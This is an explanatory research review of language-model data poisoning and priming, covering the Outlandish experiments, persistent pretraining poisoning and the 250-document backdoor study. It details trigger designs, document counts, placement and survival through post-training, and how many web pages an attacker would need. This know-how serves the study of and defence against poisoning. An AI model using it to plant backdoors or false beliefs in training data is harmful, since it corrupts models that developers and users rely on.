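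A few classical experiments reduced this resemblance. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained a version of GPT-2 further on paragraphs from books. In 3% of the paragraphs, they inserted a three-word trigger and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one based on comments of under 150 characters. The model learned to write toxic text after the trigger, so short passages inside unrelated prose can plant a behaviour. They traced the backdoor mainly to the model's early layers, combined with its initial representation of the trigger.

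Bowen and colleagues' dataset about Biden had no trigger, and the rest of its text was book excerpts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all still became markedly more hostile when answering new questions about him, so the attack needed neither a trigger nor surrounding data similar to the planted texts. But the planted texts were full answers to questions about Biden, so they demonstrated almost exactly the behavior the test measured.

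The closest classical match to the kettle sentence is the phone experiment by Wallace and colleagues. They trained a model to continue online discussions and added plain statements to its training data that the Apple iPhone was a bad product. The model then began to write negative text when given only the phone's name. This took at least 50 statements among about 50,000 comments, whereas 50 had completely changed the review classifier's predictions. The statements varied in wording, and their share of the training examples was about 1,200 times that of the kettle sentence.

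## One surprising passage shown a few times in the Outlandish experiments

The planted statements about the iPhone changed what a model wrote about the iPhone. Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind (ICLR 2025) tested whether a single passage can also change what a model writes about other things. Their experiments are the closest direct test of priming-style poisoning, because in each one they showed a model the same short passage a few times among unrelated training examples, then tested the model on prompts unrelated to the passage's claim.

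### The 1,320 passages

The team had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 passages, a collection they named Outlandish. Each passage leads up to one of 12 keywords, drawn from four themes: colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). Every keyword has 110 passages, ten in each of 11 styles. The styles run from plain fact to nonsense, as these six examples show:

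| Style | What one passage claims |
|---|---|
| Succinct real facts | Most US states require teachers to have a bachelor's degree |
| Boring story | The artist behind a smooth grey sculpture comes from Tajikistan |
| Encyclopedia entry | Early humans used a compass found in cooled lava to locate haggis |
| Exaggeration from a friend | On a strange planet, spaghetti is a cuisine that uses kangaroo |
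| Falsehood | A compass measures a geyser's temperature, and its needle settles towards the nearest haggis |
| Random words | None, since the words of a fantastical story are in random order |

The keyword stays the same while the text around it changes, so comparing the passages can show whether priming depends on the word itself or on how the passage uses it.

### How a passage enters the training data

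In each run, Sun and colleagues took an already trained model and trained it further on ordinary data, either Wikipedia articles or Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers. The model processed eight examples per update. For 20 updates in a row, or 40 in the main Wikipedia runs, they replaced one of the eight examples with the chosen passage. They then tested the model and started a separate run for the next passage, so one complete set of results took 1,320 runs. They produced ten such sets, using two sizes of PaLM 2, FLAN (an instruction-tuned relative of PaLM 2), Gemma 2B and Llama 7B.

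The surrounding text was as unrelated to the Outlandish passage as cookery pages are to the kettle sentence, but one copy of the passage made up an eighth of the examples in its batch. In the pretraining run worked out earlier, one copy of a 20-token stimulus made up only 0.0005% of the tokens in its batch. If the examples in a batch are about equally long, each Outlandish copy had roughly 25,000 times as much weight in the average gradient.

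### Scoring one passage

One of the passages describes hurricanes and ends by associating the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. In the table below, the ratio in the first row is the memorisation score, and the average of the other two ratios is the priming score. The probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Prompt | Probability of "vermilion" before | Probability after | Ratio |
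|---|---|---|---|
| The passage up to its last word | 0.00001 | 0.8 | 80,000 |
| The colour of sand | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 500 |
| The colour of polluted water | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 |

In this example, the memorisation score is 80,000 and the priming score is 300, yet the model would call sand vermilion in only one of a hundred answers. A high priming score also does not mean that every answer has changed, because one prompt with a very low starting probability can dominate the average.

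Sun and colleagues therefore checked the model's actual output by letting it write ten tokens after each prompt and counting how often the keyword appeared. It appeared more often when its measured probability had risen. In the real vermilion run, the model used the word for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin. One continuation described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", so the model kept a sensible answer and added the planted one. In other cases, the keyword replaced an answer the model had previously given with high confidence.

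The effect mostly stayed within the passage's theme. After training on a colour passage, the colour word was much less likely to leak into responses to prompts about countries or jobs than into responses to prompts about other colours, although some leakage remained.

### Surprise before training predicts priming after it

Sun and colleagues looked for a way to predict, before training, which passages would cause priming. They took eight measurements of each passage, including its length, readability, the model's loss on the whole text and the probability of the keyword given the words before it. They correlated each measurement with the logarithm of the priming score.

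The keyword's probability was the most reliable predictor of priming. The less the model expected the word, the more that word later turned up where it did not belong. Passages caused priming when the keyword's probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was above that. The same pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and both sizes of PaLM 2, and during both instruction tuning and continued pretraining. A second correlation method, which uses only the passages' rank order, gave very similar results. The paper's text does not give a single number for the strength of the relationship, so the threshold is the easiest part of the finding to use.

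The way the score is calculated does not explain the relationship. All 110 vermilion passages share the same test prompts and starting model, so the probabilities in the denominators of their priming ratios are identical. Any difference between two passages' scores must therefore come from the models after training. Repetition of the word cannot explain the difference either, because the word appeared as often in training on a dull but true sentence about vermilion as in training on a fantastical one.

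This matters for the kettle sentence because a warning about a household appliance is not very strange. If a model already gives "dangerous" a probability of one in a hundred, given the sentence up to that word, the Outlandish results suggest that training would hardly make it more likely to call toasters dangerous, however well it learned the claim. A researcher could measure this probability in seconds before training. However, none of the 12 keywords was a judgement like "dangerous", so the one-in-a-thousand threshold might not hold for such words.

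### Why surprising words might spread

Gradient size alone does not explain the threshold, because it is almost the same for a one-in-a-hundred word as for a much rarer one. But the rarer word needs a larger increase in its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the quantity training works on. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the log-odds by 4.4, while raising it from 0.00001 to 0.9 increases them by 13.7, about three times as much. Changing the weights more could cause more side effects on other prompts. Sun and colleagues considered an explanation of this kind, which implies that priming should grow as the model memorises the passage.

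They measured priming and memorisation over the first five updates on each passage. Priming rose with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The relationship also differed significantly between PaLM 2 and FLAN, which have the same architecture, so a model's earlier training must affect it. All of these models still showed the link between surprise and priming, so memorisation alone probably doesn't explain that link. Sun and colleagues say they still don't know the mechanism.

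People show a similar effect. Hearing a rare sentence structure changes a person's next choice of structure more than hearing a common one does, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* found the same effect in language models primed by prompts. The comparison with Outlandish is loose, because the human experiments concern grammar and usually measure effects on the very next sentences, while Outlandish concerns particular words and lasting changes to weights. Sun and colleagues draw a different parallel, to evidence that surprise triggers the storage of new memories in the hippocampus of mammals.

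### Three exposures were enough

In the main runs, the passage appeared in every batch for 20 updates, which is a very high concentration. Sun and colleagues also trained the smaller PaLM 2 model on Alpaca with the passage shown only once every $K$ updates. The link between surprise and priming held at every spacing they tried, up to one copy every 50 updates. With eight examples per update, that widest spacing amounts to one planted example in 400.

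With one copy every 20 updates, and 159 ordinary examples between copies, the link was already clear after three exposures. A few repetitions can therefore cause measurable priming, at least when each copy is a large part of its update. The result concerns changes in probability across many passages, and it does not mean that three exposures would make a model call sand vermilion in ordinary use.

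When the team planted two passages on different themes in the same batches, each caused about as much priming as it did alone. They did not test two passages on the same theme, such as one that calls bananas vermilion and another that calls them mauve.

Shorter stimuli may behave differently. Sun and colleagues ran the same procedure on 100 statements from CounterFact, a collection of brief false claims that each link a subject to a single wrong answer. These produced a narrower range of priming scores than the Outlandish passages. The kettle sentence is closer in form to a CounterFact statement than to a paragraph about hurricanes and joy, so the largest effects in the Outlandish runs are a poor basis for predicting its effect.

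### Rewriting a passage to make its keyword less surprising

A correlation between surprise and priming could have another cause, such as unusual grammar or more vivid imagery in the strange passages. Sun and colleagues therefore changed the keyword's probability while trying to keep the claim the same. They took the four passages that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, and had Gemini rewrite them so that the text led up to the keyword gradually.

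One of the original passages claims that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first mentions the fruit's usual yellow, then calls it a bright red-orange, and finally vermilion. The team calls this a "stepping-stone" strategy because it spreads the surprise over the intermediate words, so that the keyword, vermilion, is no longer surprising when it appears.

The rewriting cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original passages. This is much better evidence that surprise plays a causal role than the correlation alone. One obvious weakness is that the team chose the 48 passages for their extreme scores, and almost any change to an extreme case is likely to make it less extreme. However, the team also tried ordinary rewrites that rearranged the sentences, and additions that spelled out the claim's consequences.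 Both reduced priming by less than the stepping-stone versions did, so selection cannot account for the whole fall.

A harder problem is that the rewritten text introduces new words. A model trained on the banana example might now describe sand as red-orange instead of vermilion, and a score that counts only "vermilion" would improve. Sun and colleagues mention that future work could extend the measure to synonyms and related terms. It would also help to test the reverse, by taking a passage that causes no priming and making its keyword more surprising without changing its claim.

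### Removing the largest weight changes

The second remedy edits the weights after training instead of changing the text. Sun and colleagues found it by accident. Earlier research had shown that a small fraction of the weight changes from training accounts for most of what a model learns for a task. Sun and colleagues first kept only the largest 15% of changes, and as expected, the model retained both the memory of the passage and the priming. Priming fell when they kept a different 15% from just below the top, so they tried discarding the largest changes and keeping the rest.

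If $\theta$ stands for the weights, the procedure after $\tau$ updates is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-\tau} + m \odot (\theta_t^{\text{trained}} - \theta_{t-\tau})$$

Here $\theta_{t-\tau}$ are the weights from before the passage appeared, $\theta_t^{\text{trained}}$ are the weights after training, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The mask $m$ is 0 for the weights that changed most, which resets them to their old values, and 1 for all the others. The experiments used $\tau = 20$. Resetting the top 4% of changes reduced priming only mildly, so the team used 8%.

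| Model | Median fall in priming from stepping-stone rewriting | Median fall from removing the largest 8% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma 2B | 50% | About 70% |
| Llama 7B | 50% | About 50% |

The models still learned the passage, and PaLM 2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. A 96% fall would still leave a priming score of 300 at 12, so the keyword would be 12 times as likely as before training.

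Both remedies suit a developer who wants to teach a model a new fact without side effects. They are less useful against poisoning, because the model still learns the planted claim. The experiments also tested pruning under favourable conditions, with the passage in all 20 batches. In a large pretraining run, most of the biggest weight changes would come from other text, so resetting them could harm the model's general learning more than it weakens the passage's effect.

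### How long an injected fact lasts

Sun and colleagues tested each model soon after its last exposure. A real model would keep training on a lot of other text, which might erase the effect. Sun, Miller and colleagues had already studied this in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), mostly by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model on batches of two examples.

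The researchers first inserted short CounterFact statements, each 100 times at regular intervals. The model could still complete them thousands of updates after the last copy. The researchers then wrote five longer facts, also called Outlandish. One was that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago on a space toilet. They produced 200 rewordings of each fact, since a developer can filter exact repeats more easily than paraphrases. The model retained much of the content 10,000 updates after the last rewording.

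With fewer presentations (10, 50 or 200), the model forgot quickly at first, but then the forgetting levelled off, and it could still predict some of the keywords 10,000 updates later. In another test, one presentation every 1,200 updates was enough for the model to predict the keywords perfectly. That is one example in 2,400, the lowest density in either study, though still about 500 times the kettle sentence's share of documents. Sun and colleagues describe these memories as lasting tens of thousands of updates, but they report runs of only 10,000 to 15,000 updates.

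The model remembered the coherent but absurd facts longest. The team wrote two other versions of each fact, one that used the same keywords in a sensible way and one with the words in random order. The model forgot both sooner, and both caused less priming. After learning the absurd version of the mammal story, the model used the number 79 for how fast mammals run and how far they travel.

The random-order result is hard to reconcile with the idea that surprise alone drives priming. Keywords in jumbled text are also very hard to predict, so by the one-in-a-thousand rule they should cause priming too. Perhaps the model has to connect the keyword to a recognisable subject before the word can appear in other statements about that subject. But the test used only five facts, so the difference might not hold for other texts.

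The 2024 study also supports the earlier assumption about how repeated copies add up. The similarity between two directions of weight change runs from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). It was 0.88 between two successive blocks of ten presentations of a planted fact, and 0.003 between the planted fact and the ordinary fine-tuning data. Copies of the same content pushed the weights in much the same direction, and the ordinary data hardly pushed against them, which may be why the model took so long to forget.

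The 2024 study's remedy was almost the reverse of the later one. Every 500 updates, the team kept the largest 15% of weight changes and undid the rest. This reduced prediction of the planted keywords to nearly zero, with little loss on the fine-tuning task. In the 2025 experiments, keeping the largest 15% preserved the planted passage. The results probably differ because the planted text was rarer in 2024. It appeared once every 25 to 800 updates, so ordinary data probably produced most of the largest changes. In 2025 the passage was in every batch and would have produced many of them itself. A developer who did not know how often a planted text occurred would not know whether to remove the largest changes or keep them.

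### How far the results reach

All of these findings come from overlapping teams at one company, and no independent replication is known. The models are also small and old by current standards. *How New Data Pollutes LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the 2025 paper, identifies the Llama model as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The link between surprise and priming held in both sizes of PaLM 2, but neither study tested a model near the size of current commercial ones.

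The priming score measures how much one keyword leaks into other contexts. It can detect a model that calls sand vermilion, but it would miss a more negative attitude towards a product, such as a kettle, unless that attitude also affected the keyword. Detecting changes in attitude or behaviour would require other tests, such as asking the model to recommend a product or carry out a task. The passage would probably have to be different too, because a strange claim about a colour has little bearing on how a model should act.

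The experiments also started from models that had finished pretraining, and nearly every run used batches of two to eight examples. The 2024 team did train a 1-billion-parameter model with up to 32 examples per batch, and reported that planted facts lasted there too. Pretraining batches hold millions of tokens, and experiments that plant text during pretraining are needed to test whether a few surprising copies would still matter at that scale.

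## Planted documents in pretraining, as a share and as a fixed number

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted text during pretraining, then checked whether its effects lasted in the finished chatbot. They set the amount of planted text as a share of the corpus. A year later, Souly and colleagues fixed the number of planted documents instead, so the share fell as the corpus grew. The two approaches give very different estimates of how much text an attacker needs to plant. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a share of 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, while 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents total 420,000 tokens in a corpus of any size.

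### One token in every thousand

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs, 0.1% of those tokens (100 million) belonged to planted texts at random positions in the corpus. The team then turned each model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on helpful and safe answers and then applying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

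The planted texts were dialogues between a user and an assistant, laid out in the formats of five existing chatbots. None of these was the format that the team used in post-training, so an attacker would not need to know it. Separate models received dialogues for each of four goals:

| Goal | What the planted dialogues contained | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | A request, then random characters | Yes | Gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts |
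| Leaking the prompt | A request, then the same request repeated | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreaking | A harmful request, then a harmful answer | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Changing a belief | A comparison, then an answer that always favoured the same side | No | A consistent shift towards the favoured side |

The jailbreaking dialogues often made the models write incoherent text when the trigger followed a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were not capable enough to learn the intended pattern, because they had received only about 5% of the usual pretraining for models of the same design.

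The team also tried smaller shares for the gibberish attack, the strongest of the four. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still clearly worked after post-training. The lowest share they tried, 0.0001%, had no clear effect. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a share of 0.001% was always a million planted tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the share or the number of planted tokens mattered.

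### Changing a preference without a trigger

Of the four experiments, the belief experiment is the most similar to the kettle sentence. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs that differ on a matter of fact, such as which of two mountains is taller. They wrote 50 questions about each pair, used 40 in the planted dialogues and kept 10 for testing. Each planted answer was about a sentence long, and the answers about the factual pairs were always wrong.

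These dialogues were short, and they must have recurred many times to fill the planted share. If each took about 50 tokens with its formatting, 100 million tokens would hold 2 million dialogues. Only 4,000 were different (100 pairs with 40 questions each), so each would have appeared about 500 times. This is therefore one of the few pretraining experiments that planted short, repeated texts in a large amount of unrelated text and then tested the model's preferences. But the team did not vary the length of the dialogues or the number of repeats.

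On the same estimate, each belief's share of the corpus was also nearly 500 times that of the kettle sentence. Each belief received about 20,000 dialogues, or a million tokens, which is 0.001% of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues tested beliefs only at the full 0.1%, so the smallest effective dose is unknown.

To test a belief, the researchers gave the finished model a held-out question and compared the probabilities of two prepared answers. They counted the attack as successful if the answer with the planted preference was more probable. The preference carried over to questions with new wording, though the model might rarely write either answer. The researchers did not test other tasks, such as writing a shopping list.

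In one sample generated after post-training, the 7-billion-parameter model's reply to a user stated that Texas is slightly smaller than California and included invented areas for both states. Any user who asked the question could get the same answer.

Plain false claims may also survive data cleaning better than gibberish. Zhang and colleagues expect a perplexity filter to catch some gibberish, but see little in an ordinary English comparison that would trigger one. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that such rewriting removed the planted signal from gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted belief claims.

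### The same 250 documents in larger and larger corpora

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, published their study in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and corpus, with 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, using three random starting points for each number, for a total of 72 models.

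Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which is more than these parts add up to, probably because the random text split into more tokens when the training program processed it again. Together, 250 of these documents contained 420,000 tokens, about 0.00016% of the largest corpus.

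The team tested each model on 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the text the model wrote next. With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. An increase of 50 counts as clear degradation. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

Anthropic's summary of the study includes curves that show when the backdoor appeared. The last column below converts these times into an approximate number of planted documents:

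| Parameters | Training tokens | Share planted, with 250 documents | Point in training when gibberish began to rise | Planted documents seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 75% | About 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 45% | About 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 140–150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 140–150 |

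With 500 planted documents, models of all four sizes began to change after about 20–25% of training, when they had trained on 100 to 125 of those documents. The backdoor seems to need a minimum number of exposures, after which it develops quickly. A run with 100 planted documents ends at about the point where the change would begin.

The 600-million-parameter runs provide the clearest evidence against the idea that an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus to succeed. When a model of this size trained on 6 billion tokens, 100 planted documents made up 0.0028% of the corpus and the attack failed. When one trained on 24 billion tokens, the attack succeeded with 250 planted documents, even though they made up a smaller share, 0.00175%.

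But this comparison covers only a fourfold range of corpus sizes. Across the full range, the models grew along with their training data. Larger models often learn from fewer examples, as Bowen and colleagues found for most of the models they poisoned, so greater sensitivity could have cancelled out the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues consider this possibility. If it is correct, the count stayed constant because larger models were trained on proportionally more data, and the finding is not a general rule about dilution.

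The distinction matters because developers often train small models for much longer than the study did. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens uses nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, while these pretraining runs used at most 40. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at the higher ratio, where the corpus is much larger but the model is no better at learning from a few examples.

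### Spacing the documents and training past them

Pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model for every variation would have been too expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models with saved versions from many points in training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from about halfway through, keeping the optimiser's running averages.

The planted behaviour this time was a switch from English to German. The team inserted a trigger at a random place in a sequence of 2,048 tokens and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. Switching languages is more demanding than producing gibberish because the output has to remain coherent. The team varied the share of planted sequences from 0.1% to 5% over 300 updates. Models reached similar success rates after the same number of planted sequences, even though models trained with a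 lower share had seen much more clean text by then.

The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. The team took versions of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 updates and trained each on batches made up entirely of planted sequences. At the same learning rate, all three learned the behaviour after about four such batches.

Four batches contain 4,096 planted sequences, though, which is far more than 250. One reason may be that the team packed them into so few batches. In other runs, they made planted sequences 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch and inserted a planted batch every one, two or five updates. The model needed more planted sequences when each batch held more of them, while the gap between planted batches made little difference.

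Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted data. A thousand planted sequences last for about ten updates if they make up 10% of each batch, but only two if they make up 50%. The model processes all the planted sequences in one update with the same weights. When the sequences are spread over several updates, it processes each group with weights that the previous groups have already changed. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they saw the effect only when batches held many planted sequences.

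If the explanation is right, planting a short text could work fairly well, since 250 scattered copies would fall in about 250 different updates. But this assumes that an update with 20 planted tokens counts for as much as one with 1,680. Spacing the copies out might also weaken the effect. In fine-tuning with 500 planted examples, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean data lowered the effect once batches averaged fewer than one planted example. The gibberish documents were much sparser than that, with a billion tokens between them in the largest corpus, and still worked, so the limit must depend on something besides spacing, such as the behaviour or the stage of training.

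The German backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean text. In one test, the team trained on five batches of planted sequences near the end of pretraining, then on clean data for about 1,000 updates. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, so most of the drop came early. Other runs continued for at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The rate of decline depended on how the planted data had been mixed in, but not in a simple way. One backdoor declined faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 updates.

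Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. These mistakes soon disappeared, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. A backdoor planted early could therefore be weaker by the end of training but harder to find by accident.

All of these tests cover a small part of a full pretraining run, which was 300 billion tokens for Pythia. The runs from scratch don't test a long period of clean training either, because they scattered the planted documents through the whole corpus. The last of 250 such documents would typically appear with only 0.4% of training left. A sentence that appeared only on web pages in the first tenth of a corpus would be followed by much more clean training than any of these tests included.

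### Fine-tuning and the position of the planted data

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and used the matched refusals described earlier to keep it refusing when the trigger was absent. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

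They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples in total. In each case, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 planted examples. The corresponding share fell from several percent to less than a tenth of one percent. A formula fitted to these runs gives the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{b^{\beta}}$$

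where $n$ is the total number of examples, $\beta$ is the number of planted ones and $b$ is about 0.9. The total still has an effect, but a very weak one. Solving the formula for an 80% success rate shows that a hundredfold larger dataset needs only about 17% more planted examples. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same range of data, so this one is a poor guide to datasets far outside it. For the Pythia runs, the best simple formula did not include the size of the dataset at all.

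The number of planted examples needed to poison a model depends on other training choices. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number from 90 to 20. A count such as 250 therefore applies to a particular training procedure as well as a particular behaviour.

The position of the poisoned examples also mattered. For Llama, spreading them evenly through fine-tuning worked best. Placing them at the beginning mostly failed because later clean data erased the backdoor, almost completely after 100,000 clean examples. Placing them at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but had little effect if the learning rate fell over time, as it usually does in practice.

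In one experiment, by contrast, twenty planted examples had an effect at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. The researchers have no good explanation, but suggest that clean fine-tuning may move the weights to a region where the planted behaviour is harder to learn. The order of training data can evidently change the effect of a given number of examples.

Post-training that directly countered the planted behaviour was the most effective remedy. To imitate safety training, the team trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar dataset nearly eliminated it in Pythia. The post-training that left the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues intact taught general helpfulness and safety, but did not train the model to resist the trigger. A developer who does not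 suspect a particular behaviour is more likely to use this general training than the targeted kind.

### From long documents to a short sentence

The finding that 250 documents suffice may not hold for 250 copies of any text, because Souly and colleagues never varied the length of their documents. Their experiments therefore can't separate the effect of 250 documents from the effect of 420,000 tokens, just as Zhang and colleagues' experiments can't separate a share of 0.001% from a fixed count of a million tokens. 250 copies of the kettle sentence might be enough if the number of separate documents matters, but they supply only about one-seventieth of the dose if the number of tokens matters.

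Most of the 1,680 tokens might add little to the backdoor, because once a model has read a line of gibberish, it can predict from the gibberish alone that more will follow. It needs the trigger only to predict the first few random tokens. But the remaining tokens also teach the model what the target output looks like. A model has to be able to produce sustained gibberish before a trigger can elicit it, and ordinary text contains few examples.

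The gibberish dialogues of Zhang and colleagues allow a rough comparison of token and document counts, because their random replies were only 256 bytes long. If a whole dialogue averaged 300 tokens, the lowest share they tested would contain about 330 dialogues and the next about 3,300. Only the larger share had a clear effect, so the attack would have started working somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. That range includes the threshold from the later study, where 168,000 tokens failed and 420,000 succeeded. The two studies agree less well on document counts, since about 330 short dialogues had no clear effect but 250 long documents succeeded. This slightly favours tokens as the better measure. But Zhang and colleagues measured their models after post-training, which may have removed a weak backdoor.

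Anthropic makes the same assumption when it argues that the study is of limited use to attackers. Its reasoning is that an attacker who could get one page into the training data could simply make that page longer. A longer page would help only if the total number of tokens matters more than the number of separate updates. The explanation based on successive updates suggests that it would not help, at least if the page ends up in few batches.

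The gibberish documents also had an advantage over the kettle sentence. Their trigger was a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, and the same kind of output always came right after it, so a model can improve its predictions on such documents by learning one simple rule. A model trained on the kettle sentence can learn to continue the brand's name with a warning, but the sentence provides no such rule for a shopping list.

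Gibberish is also an unusually easy behaviour to install, since any random output counts as success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* raises this objection about a more serious attack, in which a model secretly sends private data to an outsider. The gibberish results in models of up to 13 billion parameters make poisoning more plausible, but they do not show that 250 documents could install such a complex behaviour in a much larger commercial model.

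Souly and colleagues accept this objection, and list harder behaviours and survival through realistic post-training as open questions. Anthropic adds that earlier work had found insecure code and jailbreaking harder to install than gibberish. The German and jailbreaking experiments partly address the objection, because both require coherent text. But they mostly used fine-tuning or thousands of planted sequences, so they extend the pattern of a constant count to these behaviours without showing that 250 documents are enough. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since tested low document counts for models that act as agents, in corpora sized to each model.

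An attacker would have to place text on many more than 250 pages, because most pages never reach the final corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* calculates how many pages are needed from the chance that each one is included. For Olmo 3's web documents, that chance is a little over 1%, so an attacker would need about 20,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. That is still a small number for an automated campaign, and far below what a fixed share would require. Zhang and colleagues defended their 0.1% share as realistic by estimating that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to control up to 0.27% of a typical corpus, which is a much larger undertaking.

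Anthropic also argues that publishing its findings helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders who don't know that a small number of documents can work might look only for large-scale manipulation. Attackers have to commit to their texts first, and defenders can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

### Why general damage follows the share

A backdoor is one specific association. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (September 2026), Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured something else, which is how much planted text worsens a model's predictions on ordinary text. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web pages mixed with gibberish or language-switching dialogues. For each one, they also trained a matching model on clean data. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of planted tokens and $P$ is perplexity on clean text, they found that

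$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the relative rise in perplexity, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the data. Halving the share halves $\Delta$ if $a$ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if $a$ is 2.

A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows where such a law could come from. Suppose that its loss on clean text is $\frac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, which is lowest when $\theta$ is zero, and that the planted text pushes on the weight with a steady force $g$. For a small share $\varepsilon$, training then minimises approximately

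$$\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2 + \varepsilon g\theta$$

The minimum is at $\theta = -\varepsilon g/h$, so the weight moves in proportion to the share. The loss on clean text rises by $\varepsilon^2 g^2/2h$, in proportion to the share squared. This increase is small because the clean loss is nearly flat around its lowest point.

This simple account predicts that $a$ is 2. In the real models, $a$ was fractional and varied with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues propose that this happens because models learn rare material slowly. In their explanation, training stops before the model reaches its minimum loss on this material, so planted text can do more harm there. They prove that such a mechanism produces fractional exponents in a simplified model, but present its application to language models as a hypothesis.

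Either exponent implies that 250 documents would do almost no general harm. Cutting the share from 0.1% to 0.00016% would reduce the damage by a factor of about 600 if $a$ were 1, and nearly 400,000 if it were 2. These experiments used larger shares than most backdoor studies, and the team warns that the law may not extend to very small ones. Still, the law agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that models with a strong backdoor wrote normally without the trigger.

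The difference between the two outcomes comes down to which clean text competes with the planted text. Suppose that $k$ planted documents follow a phrase with gibberish and $c$ clean documents follow the same phrase with normal writing. A model that had learned these frequencies would write gibberish after the phrase with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+c}$$

For an invented trigger, $c$ is zero, and adding a billion clean pages would leave it at zero because none of them would contain the phrase. The extra text therefore does not dilute the association. Perplexity on clean text, by contrast, is an average over every subject in the corpus. Adding clean pages trains the model more on predicting ordinary text, and the planted documents' share of the total training signal falls.

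Halder and colleagues' simplified model behaves similarly, although they don't apply it to triggers. In their model, each training example affects only one of many weights. If a weight receives many clean examples, the influence of the planted ones shrinks to their share of that weight's examples, but if it receives only a few, a single planted example can change it a lot.

The formula leaves out how hard the association is to learn. It implies that one document would be enough for an invented trigger, but 100 were not enough. It also assumes that text without the phrase doesn't weaken the association. That can't be entirely right, because clean training weakened the German backdoor, and Wei and colleagues found that memory of a planted text weakens as the corpus around it grows.

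With those reservations, it predicts different results for different effects of the kettle sentence. The other 300 million pages in the imagined corpus never mention the brand, so its name would work much like an invented trigger, and adding unrelated pages should do little to protect it. A general fear of kettles or toasters would have to outweigh the influence of every page about kitchens. A well-known brand would be in between. If 5,000 clean pages discussed it, the 250 planted ones would make up nearly 5% of all the pages about it. In a corpus fifty times as large, with 250,000 such clean pages, they would make up 0.1%.

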